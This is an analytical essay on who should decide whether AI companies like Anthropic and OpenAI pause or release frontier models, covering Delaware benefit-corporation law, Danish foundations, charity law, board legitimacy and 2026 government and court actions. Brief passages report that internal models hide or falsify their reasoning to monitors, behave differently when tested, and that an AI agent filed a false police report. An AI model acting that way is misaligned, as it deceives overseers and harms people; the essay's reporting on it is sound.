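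Investors may also tolerate more caution than he expected. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model, and its shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading, according to a Reuters report cited in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). But one morning's trading is weak evidence, and the delay was short. Amodei also proposed a law that would slow Anthropic's rivals, and investors may have liked that proposal more than the delay.

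Employees can push a company toward preserving itself or toward caution. OpenAI's staff helped to bring Altman back in 2023, but in July 2026 employees of several AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, saying that society may need "the option to buy time" (Reece, 2026). A copy of the list of signatures has 1,134 names, 533 of them from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI (akrolsmir, 2026). A company that ignored these people could lose some of them. But signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up stock, and most of them were asking for everyone to slow down, which would not put their own employer behind.

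### Slowing down together

If all the leading developers slowed down at once, none would have to choose between its mission and its survival. In the example, a common limit that removed the two points of risk added by racing would bring the risk back to 8.5 per cent without changing anyone's chance of leading. Coordinating such a slowdown is difficult. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies to players in a game where each does better by continuing, whatever the others do, although all would prefer that everyone slowed.

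Appeals alone have failed before. In a 2023 open letter, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, asked developers to pause their largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no company paused. Lawfare concludes that a pause must be collective and that the companies must be able to verify it.

The July letter was more modest. Its signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown (AI Futures Project, *How to pace the US frontier*). The letter was not an Anthropic document, but Amodei took up its language in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that outside evaluators work inside every leading company, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that governments seek an understanding with authoritarian states.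 Amodei said that pacing does not mean halting, and he thought even an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk. Sam Altman replied that he agreed and that OpenAI would also bring in evaluators (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*).

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026), who studies technology and politics, accepts that Amodei means what he says but does not trust him to set the pace. He argues that all the proposals benefit Anthropic, which was winning the race and had not delayed its listing. He also doubts that embedded evaluators would stay independent. If they were paid a fifth as much as the staff at the next desk, they would eventually apply for jobs at the company, and if they were paid the same, they would depend on people invested in it. He says bank supervisors can do similar work because governments require banks to accept them.

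A proposal can be right even if it benefits its author, and Amodei had asked governments to make evaluators compulsory. Karpf's point about independence is harder to answer. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) raises a similar suspicion about the timing of Anthropic's call in June for an option to slow down, which came days after the company had reportedly filed for its listing.

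Anthropic's actions since then make its position more credible. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved more than 100 technical staff from improving its models to projects such as alignment. Amodei said no particular incident caused the delay.

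Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next one. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days of every company. The difference gives a rough idea of how much caution competition removes, since Anthropic's leaders think the longer wait is right but will accept only 14 days while their rivals are free to move faster.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" and "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". He was commenting on earlier slowdowns, but his point also applies to this one because a company can end a voluntary delay whenever it likes. Tallarita similarly wrote in 2023 that corporate governance could help during a transition but could not be "a long-term substitute for the public governance of catastrophic risks" (Board Agenda).

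### Keeping the strongest models inside

Some employees have suggested another compromise, in which a company continues to develop its strongest models but doesn't release them. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates about this inside the two companies. Some thought the companies could solve the safety problems, and others wanted them to stop training new models entirely. Several employees feared that executives would choose profit over safety. Sources who talk to a reporter are probably more worried than their colleagues, so the article can't establish how common these views are.

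An internal-only policy fits the argument for survival well, because the company would stay at the frontier without exposing the public to its most dangerous models. It could still sell weaker models, or use the strongest ones itself for science and mathematics. Outsiders could not use an unreleased model to write malware or design a weapon unless they stole it.

But the Hugging Face break-in happened during internal tests, so withholding a model from release does not prevent every danger. A company can also use an unreleased model to build a more powerful one, which could speed up the AI race without the public knowing. At OpenAI, a policy of withholding models would also leave the safety committee with fewer releases to review.

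Outsiders would also find the company's motives hard to judge. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* discusses Anthropic's decision to keep some of its Mythos model's abilities to itself, and quotes an X user who said that sincere caution often looks the same as an attempt to entrench one's own power.

Mills's sources also doubted that a careful company would be much safer than its rivals. They said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false account of it for the people monitoring them. One researcher expected that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". If nobody knows how to control such models, being careful helps less. If the careful company's risk in the example were 9 per cent instead of 5, its presence would reduce the total by only 0.3 points, and leaving would be the better choice if the race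 sped up even slightly.

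## What directors owe under each kind of mandate

If the directors of an AI company came to believe that holding back a model or closing the company would make the public safer, their legal duties would determine whether they could do so and whether anyone could make them. Delaware law governs both OpenAI and Anthropic, but OpenAI's directors have a stricter duty on safety. The board of a Danish foundation and the trustees of an American charity have different duties from the directors of either company.

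| Who decides | Whose interest counts | What they may trade off | May the company shrink or die? | Who can sue them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish foundation board | The foundation's purpose | Only the goals in the charter | If the charter allows it, sometimes with official consent | The authority, the board, the founder or someone with a special interest under the charter |
| Ordinary Delaware director | Stockholders | Profit now against profit later | If that is best for stockholders | Stockholders |
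| Charitable trustee | The purpose or beneficiaries in the deed | Different ways of serving them | If that serves the purpose and the deed allows it | The attorney general, and sometimes people with a special interest |
| PBC director | Stockholders, affected people and the public benefit | Any of these against the others | If the directors balance all three | Stockholders with 2 per cent of the shares, or $2 million of listed shares if that is less |
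| OpenAI director on safety | The mission | One part of the mission against another | If the mission requires it | Probably the foundation and other large stockholders; the attorneys general can enforce OpenAI's commitments |

### Danish foundation boards

Section 38 of the Danish act on enterprise foundations requires the board to serve only the foundation's purpose and interests (Retsinformation, *Bekendtgørelse af lov om erhvervsdrivende fonde*). The Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Laws Governing Foundations in Denmark* accordingly describes the foundation as independent of all interests except those in its objectives.

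Denmark also has national recommendations for foundation boards. Wonderful Copenhagen's *Anbefalinger for god Fondsledelse* (2025) explains that foundations need the public to trust that they act properly and with respect for society. A board must report whether it follows each recommendation and explain any departure. Respect for society might lead a board to consider people its company could harm, but it does not make their safety part of the foundation's purpose.

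A board with a duty to the purpose can still take some risks. The European Law Institute's model law would have foundation directors take calculated risks to serve the purpose, and would protect their business decisions from second-guessing in court.

Directors of Danish foundations can be liable for damages if they are negligent. According to Ørberg and colleagues, the board, the supervising authority, the founder and anyone with a special interest under the charter can sue them, but beneficiaries normally cannot. A scientist who relies on the Carlsberg Foundation's grants therefore could not usually sue its board for neglecting the foundation's purpose. A stranger injured by the company could seek damages from the company, but would have an even weaker claim that the foundation's directors had failed in their duty.

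Officials and auditors partly make up for this. Foundation managers have no owners to check them, so the law requires them to document any contract they make with the foundation, according to a document from the Folketinget, the Danish parliament. The auditor must tell the Danish Business Authority at once about any significant breach of the law or the charter. The authority can appoint investigators, order the board to comply and remove directors who prove unfit. But a company can endanger strangers without breaking either the law or its foundation's charter, and then the authority would have no breach to correct.

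### Ordinary directors and the business judgment rule

*Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* (2013), a briefing by the law firm Akin Gump, describes the traditional duty of an ordinary company's directors as maximising stockholder value. Directors may consider employees, customers or neighbours if this helps stockholders in the long run. They may also shrink or close the company, for example if its assets would sell for more than the business is worth.

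Courts apply the duty loosely because of the business judgment rule, which presumes that directors made a proper decision if they informed themselves, acted in good faith and had no conflict of interest. A court does not ask whether it would have decided the same way. A board could therefore delay a dangerous product on the ground that an accident would ruin the company's reputation, and a stockholder who sued would probably lose.

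The rule helps directors much less if they openly say they are giving up stockholders' money to protect strangers. It mainly protects their choice of how to reach the proper goal, and they would be pursuing a different one. The rule also protects a board that releases the product, since a court would be just as reluctant to question that decision.

### Charities and *Oberly v. Kirby*

The trustees of a charitable trust must follow the purpose their donor chose, even if they come to think another cause matters more. If the donor's terms become impossible or irrelevant, a court can modify them under a doctrine called cy pres. Courts traditionally try to make the change the donor would have wanted (Brody 2004). Trustees of a school could not use this doctrine to put public safety first just because their company had become dangerous, since the school would still need the money.

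The OpenAI Foundation is a charitable corporation, and Delaware treats such corporations more flexibly than trusts. The Delaware Supreme Court explained the difference in *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), a case about a foundation that Fred M. Kirby set up in 1931. By 1985 the foundation had 80 per cent of its assets in a company called Alleghany. Kirby's grandson chaired Alleghany and was president of the foundation's board. His brother and two sisters were the foundation's other directors.

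A federal tax on foundations with large business holdings gave the foundation a strong reason to sell most of its Alleghany shares by 1986. It exchanged them for American Express shares that Alleghany owned. Fred later removed his siblings from the foundation's board, and they sued. The state's attorney general, Charles Oberly, joined the case and argued that the exchange had been unfair to the charity.

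The court rejected all the claims. It held that judges may not second-guess a charity's ordinary decisions any more than those of a business. But because a charity has a limited purpose, its directors have a "special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". They exceed their powers if they do something that clearly threatens either.

For a foundation that only makes grants, the two parts of this duty usually require the same thing, because losing assets means giving less away. They could conflict at the OpenAI Foundation, where a long halt might advance the mission but destroy much of the endowment. The better reading is probably that the goals come first, since the assets exist to serve them. But the court did not have to rank the two, so a critic of the halt could also cite the case.

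*Oberly* also suggests that a court may leave a charity's director in office even after he violates its charter. The Kirby foundation's certificate required at least three members, who elected its directors, yet Fred had been the only member for eleven years. He then secretly appointed his wife and children as members. The court found that his long delay in filling the vacancies had violated the certificate, but did not remove him. By then he had filled them, and nobody had proved that the foundation had lost money or that he had profited.

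The attorney general complained that the foundation's beneficiaries had to depend on "the inclination and budget of a public official". The court replied that Delaware law gives him the job of protecting them. If he does not challenge a deal in which directors have a conflict of interest, he in effect approves it for the beneficiaries.

Other states have similar officials. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General (2018) tells charity boards that the office has a duty to protect the public's interest in charitable assets. An official with that duty has a clear reason to act if directors waste a charity's money, but less reason if they make money for the charity by endangering strangers.

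Courts sometimes let other people sue if they have a "special interest" in a charity. The D.C. Court of Appeals allowed the directors of one charity to sue its trustees on this ground, but the alumni of the Hershey school did not get standing in Pennsylvania. The test fits a mission for humanity badly because the person suing must have an interest that sets them apart from the general public, which a threat to everyone does not provide.

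### Sections 365 and 367

Delaware created the public benefit corporation in August 2013. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* defines a public benefit broadly enough to include a "reduction of negative effects" on people other than stockholders, so preventing a disaster qualifies. Section 365 requires directors to balance this benefit with the interests of stockholders and of people the company affects, but does not specify how much weight each should get.

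The same section makes this balance hard to enforce. Its public benefit provisions create no duty to the people who would benefit or suffer. Directors who make an informed and disinterested decision about the balance satisfy their duties to the company and its stockholders, unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" of it. Very few decisions by a serious board would fail that test. Even if one did, it would not count as disloyalty or bad faith unless a director had a conflict of interest or the certificate provided otherwise.

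Section 367 limits who can sue over the balance. The plaintiffs must together own at least 2 per cent of the company's shares. If the company is listed, shares worth $2 million are enough when that is less than 2 per cent. An earlier version, in the Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2018), allowed stockholders above the threshold to bring a derivative suit, a claim on the company's behalf. The current version bars anyone below the threshold from bringing any kind of suit to enforce the balance.

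Anthropic's stock market listing greatly lowered this threshold. At the offering price, a plaintiff now needs about 24,000 shares, worth $2 million, instead of 2 per cent of the company's roughly 17 billion shares, worth about $28 billion. OpenAI is not yet listed, so plaintiffs would need 2 per cent, which was worth about $10 billion at the company's October 2025 valuation.

A safety campaign could raise $2 million, buy Anthropic shares and sue if the directors ignored the public's interests. It would normally need to have owned the shares when the board made the decision it was challenging, and it would still face the lenient test in section 365. But it might learn something from the company's documents, and the directors would have to explain how they reached the decision. An investor who thought the company was too cautious could sue on the same terms.

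The company must also report to its stockholders at least every two years on how well it has served its public benefit. It chooses its own objectives and standards, and the law does not require it to publish the report.

### OpenAI's directors on safety

OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission when deciding safety and security matters. Delaware News (2025) lists this condition among the commitments Delaware's attorney general obtained. According to Not For Private Gain, the attorneys general define these matters to include every action and decision by members of the Safety and Security Committee, so the committee can bring a release under the rule by considering it.

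An investor who lost money because of a halt might challenge the rule itself. OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General describes the rule as consistent with section 141(a), Delaware's general provision on board powers. But section 365 requires the directors of every PBC to balance, and contains no exception for safety. The investor could argue that OpenAI's certificate cannot remove this requirement. The challenge would probably fail, because the directors could reply that a board that balances may still give public safety great weight.

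Someone who thought the directors too reckless would find it harder to sue. The foundation's directors owe duties to the nonprofit's public beneficiaries, but the beneficiaries have to rely on an attorney general to enforce those duties. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* reports that both attorneys general reserved the right to go to court if OpenAI did not meet their conditions. Large stockholders could perhaps sue too, but they would have little reason to object to a release that made them money.

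### One release, five boards

Sarah Kreps, a technology policy scholar at Cornell University, told Ortutay that the real test for a public benefit corporation comes when the public benefit becomes costly. A hypothetical decision shows what each kind of board could do in that situation.

A company worth $1.5 trillion has a new AI model ready. A year's delay would make it safe but would cost the company $20 billion. Releasing it now would carry a 1-in-1,000 chance of a disaster that costs outsiders $50 trillion and bankrupts the company. The release would be legal, and for simplicity each board can make the decision itself.

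The expected harm to outsiders is $50 trillion divided by 1,000, or $50 billion. The company can lose no more than its own value, so its expected loss is $1.5 trillion divided by 1,000, or $1.5 billion. If everyone's losses count, the company should delay, because it would spend $20 billion to avoid $51.5 billion of expected losses. If only the company's losses count, it should release the model, which leaves it $18.5 billion better off on average.

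A board that counted only the company's losses would prefer delay if the chance of disaster rose above about 1 in 75, or above about 1 in 2,600 if it also counted outsiders' losses. When the chance is between these two figures, directors who agree on every fact can have opposite duties because their mandates cover different losses.

The directors of an ordinary Delaware company would probably release the model. They could delay if they honestly believed that a release would cost the company more than these figures suggest, perhaps because customers would lose trust in it. They would take a legal risk if they recorded in the minutes that they delayed only to protect strangers.

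The directors of a PBC such as Anthropic could either delay the model or release it. They would delay if they gave a stranger's dollar the same weight as a stockholder's. They would release it if they valued a stranger's dollar at less than about 37 cents, because $50 billion multiplied by 0.37 is $18.5 billion. Section 365 does not set this weight. A court would almost certainly accept either decision from directors who had studied the risk and had no conflict of interest.

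OpenAI's directors would have to delay, because they could consider only the danger and not the $20 billion loss to stockholders. They could avoid this result if they found that a delay would harm the mission. For example, a delay might protect nobody if a careless competitor would release an equally dangerous model within weeks.

Taken literally, their rule would also forbid a release with a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster if no benefit to the mission outweighed the danger. Every new model carries some risk, so the directors could never release anything unless they counted benefits such as better medicine or stronger defences against hackers. Customers pay for many of these benefits, so commercial success will often look like progress on the mission, which in practice leaves the directors more room than the rule's wording suggests.

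Trustees who owned the company for the benefit of a school would probably release the model. If they owned a third of the company, a delay would cost the trust about $6.7 billion and avoid an expected loss of $0.5 billion. A prudent trustee might worry about having so much money in one risky company, but the usual remedy is to sell some shares. The trustees' decision would change if the deed named protection from disasters as the trust's purpose.

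A Danish board with a survival-first charter would probably delay the release. Losing $20 billion, about 1.3 per cent of the company's value, would not threaten the company, whereas a release might destroy it. The board would prefer to delay if it thought losing the company would be at least 13 times as bad as its market value implies, which seems plausible for a foundation that exists to keep the company alive. The board might need the Business Authority's consent to support the release, if the authority saw it as an extraordinary step that put the charter at risk.

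This caution would depend only on the danger to the company, so the board would release the model if delaying it had a 1-in-500 chance of destroying the business. A foundation that put its beneficiaries' income first would probably release it either way, for the same reason as the school's trustees.

### Directors on two boards

Danish law allows some overlap between the leadership of a foundation and its company. A foundation's chair may not also be an executive of a company the foundation controls unless the authority makes an exception. Lars Rebien Sørensen could therefore chair both the Novo Nordisk Foundation and Novo Nordisk, but he would have needed an exception to also be the company's chief executive.

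A Danish foundation director must also stay out of decisions about contracts or lawsuits in which they have a significant interest that may conflict with the foundation's. Under the European Law Institute's rule, foundation directors who also sit on the company's board would receive a fixed fee, so that their pay would not rise with the company's profits.

*Oberly* shows how Delaware treats a deal between a charity and a company that share directors. Fred Kirby and his brother sat on the boards of both Alleghany and the foundation. They stayed away when Alleghany's board voted on the exchange of shares, but voted for it as directors of the foundation. The court held that both brothers had a conflict of interest, as did their sisters, who owned Alleghany stock but did not sit on its board.

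The foundation had no independent directors to approve the exchange, so its four directors had to prove that the deal was entirely fair in both price and process. The court accepted an exchange at market prices, even though the foundation had not asked an investment bank whether the price was fair.

The same problem would arise if the OpenAI Foundation agreed to give up its special voting shares for a payment from the company. Nine of the foundation's eleven directors would be on both sides of the deal because they also sit on the company's board. They can outvote the other two, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, but those two could form an independent committee to approve the deal. Without that approval, the directors might have to defend the deal in court.

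A decision to release a model is different because it is not a deal between the foundation and the company. On safety, the shared directors also have nearly the same duty on both boards, which is to serve the mission. This removes much of the formal conflict, but the same people would still be reviewing their own decision. Their duties differ on other matters. If the foundation asked for more of the company's researchers, for example, a shared director would have to pursue the mission on the foundation's board and consider investors' profits on the company's.

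PBC law is more relaxed about directors who own stock. Under section 365, owning shares does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest in a balancing decision, unless it would do so in an ordinary company. An Anthropic founder with $20 billion of shares could vote to release a model and still count as disinterested. The Kirby sisters' shares in Alleghany counted against them because Alleghany was the other party to the deal, and the sisters might have favoured it at the foundation's expense.

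### Permission to stop and a duty to stop

A board with permission to stop can order a halt without losing a lawsuit to its investors. Without that protection, directors who fear being sued may choose the profitable course even when they think it is wrong. But the permission does not help the public if the directors do not want to stop. Section 365 gives a PBC board this permission and protects it equally if it carries on.

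Charity law comes closer to imposing a duty. *Nonprofit Governance*, a legal guide, describes a "duty of obedience", under which a charity's board must ensure that the organisation uses its resources only for its stated mission. A New York court relied on this duty in a 1999 hospital case, though not all authorities recognise it as separate from directors' other duties. If continuing to build AI clearly worked against a charity's mission, this duty would require its board to stop. However, the board itself would normally make that judgment, and under *Oberly* a court would be slow to disagree.

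OpenAI's mission-only rule has the same weakness. It limits what directors may consider, which leaves them only one lawful choice in the invented example, where they know the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000. In a real decision they would have to estimate that chance. A director who estimated it at 1 in a million could approve the release without breaking the rule, and an attorney general would have to show that the estimate was dishonest or careless.

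A company could create a firmer duty by writing a trigger into its certificate of incorporation, such as a requirement that the board delay a release whenever outside evaluators put the chance of a catastrophe above 1 in 10,000. The certificate could also make a failure to delay a breach of the duty of loyalty, which section 365 allows. Stockholders would still be the ones with standing to sue, so the company would need to give an outsider, such as an attorney general, a contractual right to enforce the trigger.

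A Danish foundation must get official consent before taking extraordinary actions that could endanger the foundation or its charter. A similar rule for AI companies would require consent before actions that could endanger the public.

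## What gives a board the right to decide for the public

The law lets the directors of OpenAI and Anthropic make decisions that could endanger or protect people all over the world. Their legitimacy, meaning their right to make those decisions, could come from legal authority, consent, competence or accountability.

Someone has legal authority when a law or a valid contract gives them the power to decide. People consent when they agree to a decision, or to the way of choosing who makes it. Competence means knowing enough to decide well. Accountability means that others can demand reasons from whoever decides, and can remove them if they decide badly. A person can have one of these without the others. For example, a surgeon may be very competent and still have no right to operate on a patient who has refused.

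### What a foundation board can point to

A foundation board gets its authority from a gift. J.C. Jacobsen owned his brewery and had the right to decide who would control it after his death. His charter limits what the Carlsberg Foundation's directors may do, and the Danish Business Authority can remove those who prove unfit. The public did not elect the directors, but few people would say they need public votes to decide what to do with the foundation's own shares.

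However, a founder can give away only the rights he has. Jacobsen had no right to endanger strangers, so he could not pass one on. The Hershey trustees ran into a similar limit in 2002. Their deed allowed them to sell the company, but the people who expected to lose their jobs had never agreed to the deed, and an elected official took their side.

Foundation boards seldom have to decide for the public what is safe, because governments have already chosen who makes that judgement. Novo Nordisk cannot sell a new drug until a public regulator approves it, so its directors never have to decide alone that a drug is safe enough. Congress does not require such approval for AI models, which leaves much of that judgement to the companies.

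### What the AI boards can claim

The two AI boards have sound legal authority. In July 2026 Delaware's Court of Chancery held that the directors of a public benefit corporation "must balance" stockholders' financial interests with those of other people, according to Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor*. A board that gave up some profit to protect the public would be using a legal power.

In practice, an executive may decide for the public before any director does. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, or a designee, makes the final decision that a model is safe enough to release, unless the Safety and Security Committee intervenes. Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas School of Law, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule in Anthropic's prospectus that leaves such decisions to the board.

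Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic can show that the public has agreed to let it decide for them. Customers accept terms of use, and investors accept that they may lose money. But people who have never used a chatbot have accepted nothing, even though a model could harm them, and they cannot vote out an OpenAI director or an Anthropic trustee.

Anthropic relies more on competence. When Ben Bernanke joined its Long-Term Benefit Trust in July, Anthropic (2026) emphasised that the trustees have expertise and own no shares in the company. Bernanke led the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis and later won a Nobel Prize.

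The Federal Reserve also makes decisions for millions of people who never voted for its leaders, but Congress created it and can change its powers. Bernanke needed a president's nomination and the Senate's approval to lead it, and he had to explain his decisions to Congress. Anthropic's trust appointed him itself and answers to no elected body. An unelected board can have a public mandate only if elected officials grant it and can take it back. Without that, Frazier says, choosing five trustees is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

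### The argument over halting a technology people want

The case against letting such a board order a halt starts with the benefits people would lose. Hundreds of millions of people had access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the World Health Organization's Africa office now produces its situation report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour, instead of up to a day. Directors who stopped the next model would withhold this kind of help from people who wanted it and had no say in the decision. Expertise in AI would not tell them how much danger a society should accept in return for better medicine. They might also use safety as an excuse to impose their own politics, a concern close to Fried and Reiter's.

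One reply to the objection that nobody elected the board is that the same people decide when the company carries on. If being unelected means they have no right to halt a model, it is hard to see what gives them the right to release one that might cause a disaster. Bhaskar Chakravorti, a business scholar at Tufts University, has worked with Oxfam on a register of AI risks that now has 103 entries. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026), he writes that people have borne the costs of these risks "mostly without consent or return".

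The disagreement is largely about what should happen when nobody has asked the public. Opponents of a halt treat release as the default and want directors to justify stopping it, while supporters treat the present level of danger as the default and want directors to justify adding to it. Lawmakers have chosen different defaults for different products. A company may not sell a drug until a regulator approves it, but it may sell most software until something goes wrong. Congress has not clearly chosen a default for advanced AI, so neither side can settle the disagreement by citing existing rules.

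A halt at one company needs less justification than a halt across the industry. A company can normally stop selling something without a public mandate, and its customers can go to a competitor. They couldn't do that if every leading developer stopped at once. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over AI Slowdown Pact* (Tanaka, 2026) reports that four subscribers sued AI companies in September over an alleged agreement of this kind, which they say has hurt paying customers.

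A board's right to decide also depends on whether its decision can be reversed. A board that delays a model for three months can still release it, and the public can debate the release in the meantime, but nobody can undo a release that helps someone start an epidemic. Delay can also do permanent harm, since patients may die waiting for a treatment. A board without a public mandate therefore has a reasonable claim to order a short halt that gives lawmakers time to act, but a much weaker claim to stop a useful technology permanently.

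### Hidden terms and unofficial vetoes

People cannot judge a board's authority if they don't know its terms. Anthropic kept its trust agreement private for three years after announcing the trust. An online forum post, *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, argued that the company could at least have published the percentages needed to overrule the trustees, and that its silence suggested the terms were weak. On 22 October 2026, Bilanz still described the rules as undisclosed.

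Anthropic filed the agreement with its prospectus four days later. The suspicion was partly right, since the founders and employees, acting together, can overrule the trustees. But the terms became public only because Anthropic was selling shares. People whom its models might harm had as much reason as investors to read the terms, but no similar right to see them.

California's attorney general has published the agreement that allows OpenAI's safety committee to halt a release, so the public can read about the committee's main power. But Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to know how well a company is governed because the law requires so little disclosure.

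Staff and investors can also block a board without any formal right to do so, as they did at OpenAI in 2023. Their revolt might count as a way for the people who build the technology to give or refuse consent. But many of them had money at stake, and they owed the public no duty. People outside the company had no comparable way to block a release.

Fortune (2026) counts only three companies that have ever let people charged with protecting a mission override investors. One of these arrangements failed, another had already broken down once, and the third was Anthropic's. Three cases are too few to prove much, and the count leaves out the Danish foundations, which can outvote investors at every general meeting. Those foundations usually want their companies to survive, so employees have little reason to revolt.

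### The government's order of June 2026

An elected government has a better claim than any company to decide for the public. In June 2026 the American government took two of Anthropic's models off the market, but it did so in a way that made little use of that claim.

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order for a "voluntary framework" covering the most advanced models. The National Security Agency would use a classified test to decide which models qualified. Developers would give the government access to those models 30 days before sharing them with "trusted partners", a term the order did not define. The order stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing.

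Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those who worked for the company. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to switch off both models for everyone to comply. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

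The government's letter did not explain its security concern in detail. Anthropic believed officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. The company said the method had exposed a few minor software flaws that were already known, and that other public models could find them without a workaround. The letter was the government's only written explanation to the company, so outsiders could not tell whether officials had overreacted or Anthropic was playing down the danger.

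On 26 June the department allowed selected organisations to use Mythos 5 again. In its letter, the department mentioned that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on standards and releases but gave no details, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Fable 5 was back by 1 July. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

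American voters had at least chosen the president, and they can replace his party. The administration's legal authority was more doubtful. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the administration had in effect begun to license AI models without explicit authority from Congress. Two weeks after the order to Anthropic, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and it waited until July for approval to launch the model broadly. The Center opposes the administration on many issues, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same conclusion in June.

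The government was weakest on accountability, because voters cannot judge a decision without knowing the reasons for it. Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still unpublished in October. Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and refusing it to the other.

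An American president's mandate also comes only from American voters. People in Denmark or Kenya bear some of the risk from American models, but they cannot vote for the president who decides whether to withdraw them.

Government approval can make companies look more legitimate without giving the public a say. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026), published four days before the withdrawal order, argues that the voluntary scheme lets leading developers "borrow the legitimacy of the state". The executive order told agencies to design the framework with AI developers and mentioned no other group. The article also quotes an OpenAI executive as saying that no single lab should decide alone how to evaluate advanced systems. That view is sensible, but a private agreement between officials and companies would not satisfy it very well.

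Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models. It wants the law to set out a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The public could reasonably ask the company to meet the same standard in its own decisions.

### Asking a court to stop the companies

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They also sued the OpenAI Foundation, whose safety committee is supposed to prevent the kind of harm they describe.

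Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites the companies' own warnings as evidence against them. It quotes Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world". It also lists recent incidents, including one in which an AI agent submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police. The nonprofits argue that the companies do not fully understand their systems and have no reliable way to control them.

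A court has legal authority, hears both sides and gives its reasons in public. But the nonprofits face a difficult case, because California lets private parties sue under this law only if they have lost money or property themselves, which is hard to show for a disaster that has not happened. The nonprofits also have no more mandate from humanity than Anthropic's trustees do.

The suit could also make companies less candid. Chakravorti points out that Anthropic had warned investors that its statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". The nonprofits used them 17 days after the company filed that warning. If being honest about danger exposes companies to lawsuits, executives will have a reason to say less, and outsiders will find it harder to judge their decisions.

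### What outside checks would add

Independent evaluators would mainly add knowledge. Gadinis credits Anthropic with writing influential safety rules and explaining how it applies them, but thinks it is weakest at monitoring its own failures. He looks to an independent evaluator to fill that gap. He notes that in scandals from Enron to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, insiders knew about the problem well before outsiders did. At an AI company, even insiders may not know. Anthropic has warned that its models sometimes behave differently when they detect a test, and that it may lose track of its own processes as its model Claude writes most of its code.

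Anthropic has chosen the consulting firm Accenture for some of this work. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026), it promised evaluators access comparable to an employee's and said each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years.

But there are no standards yet for what these evaluators may see or how they should report it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture, although Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses use AI, so it may not want to see models withdrawn. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) asks whether the arrangement will produce meaningful oversight. It would be more likely to if evaluators had to send serious findings to someone outside the company, such as a state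 attorney general, because otherwise a board could ignore them.

An easier step is to publish the documents that govern a trust or safety committee. Journalists and officials could then check who can overrule whom and notice when a company breaks its own rules, though the people at risk still could not remove any of the decision-makers.

Chakravorti proposes that Anthropic also publish a "Public Risk Statement". Anthropic's prospectus describes harms to outsiders as possible costs to the company. He found that it mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of human skills. The statement would explain who checks an AI system's work and whether those people have the time and authority to overrule it.

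Many of his examples are harms that have already happened, such as a Polish doctor who became less skilled after relying on an algorithm. To help with catastrophes, the statement would also have to include the company's estimate of the danger and the conditions under which the company would stop, and it would need legal force. Companies are careful with a prospectus because investors can sue them for misleading statements, but they could fill an unenforceable document with good intentions.

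Public representation would add some consent to a board's decisions. After Anthropic warned large companies about the hacking abilities of its Mythos model, an article in Tech Policy Press argued that workers and watchdog groups needed to be included too. Anthropic has surveyed 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries about what they want from AI, but they had already chosen to use its product, and their answers did not bind the company.

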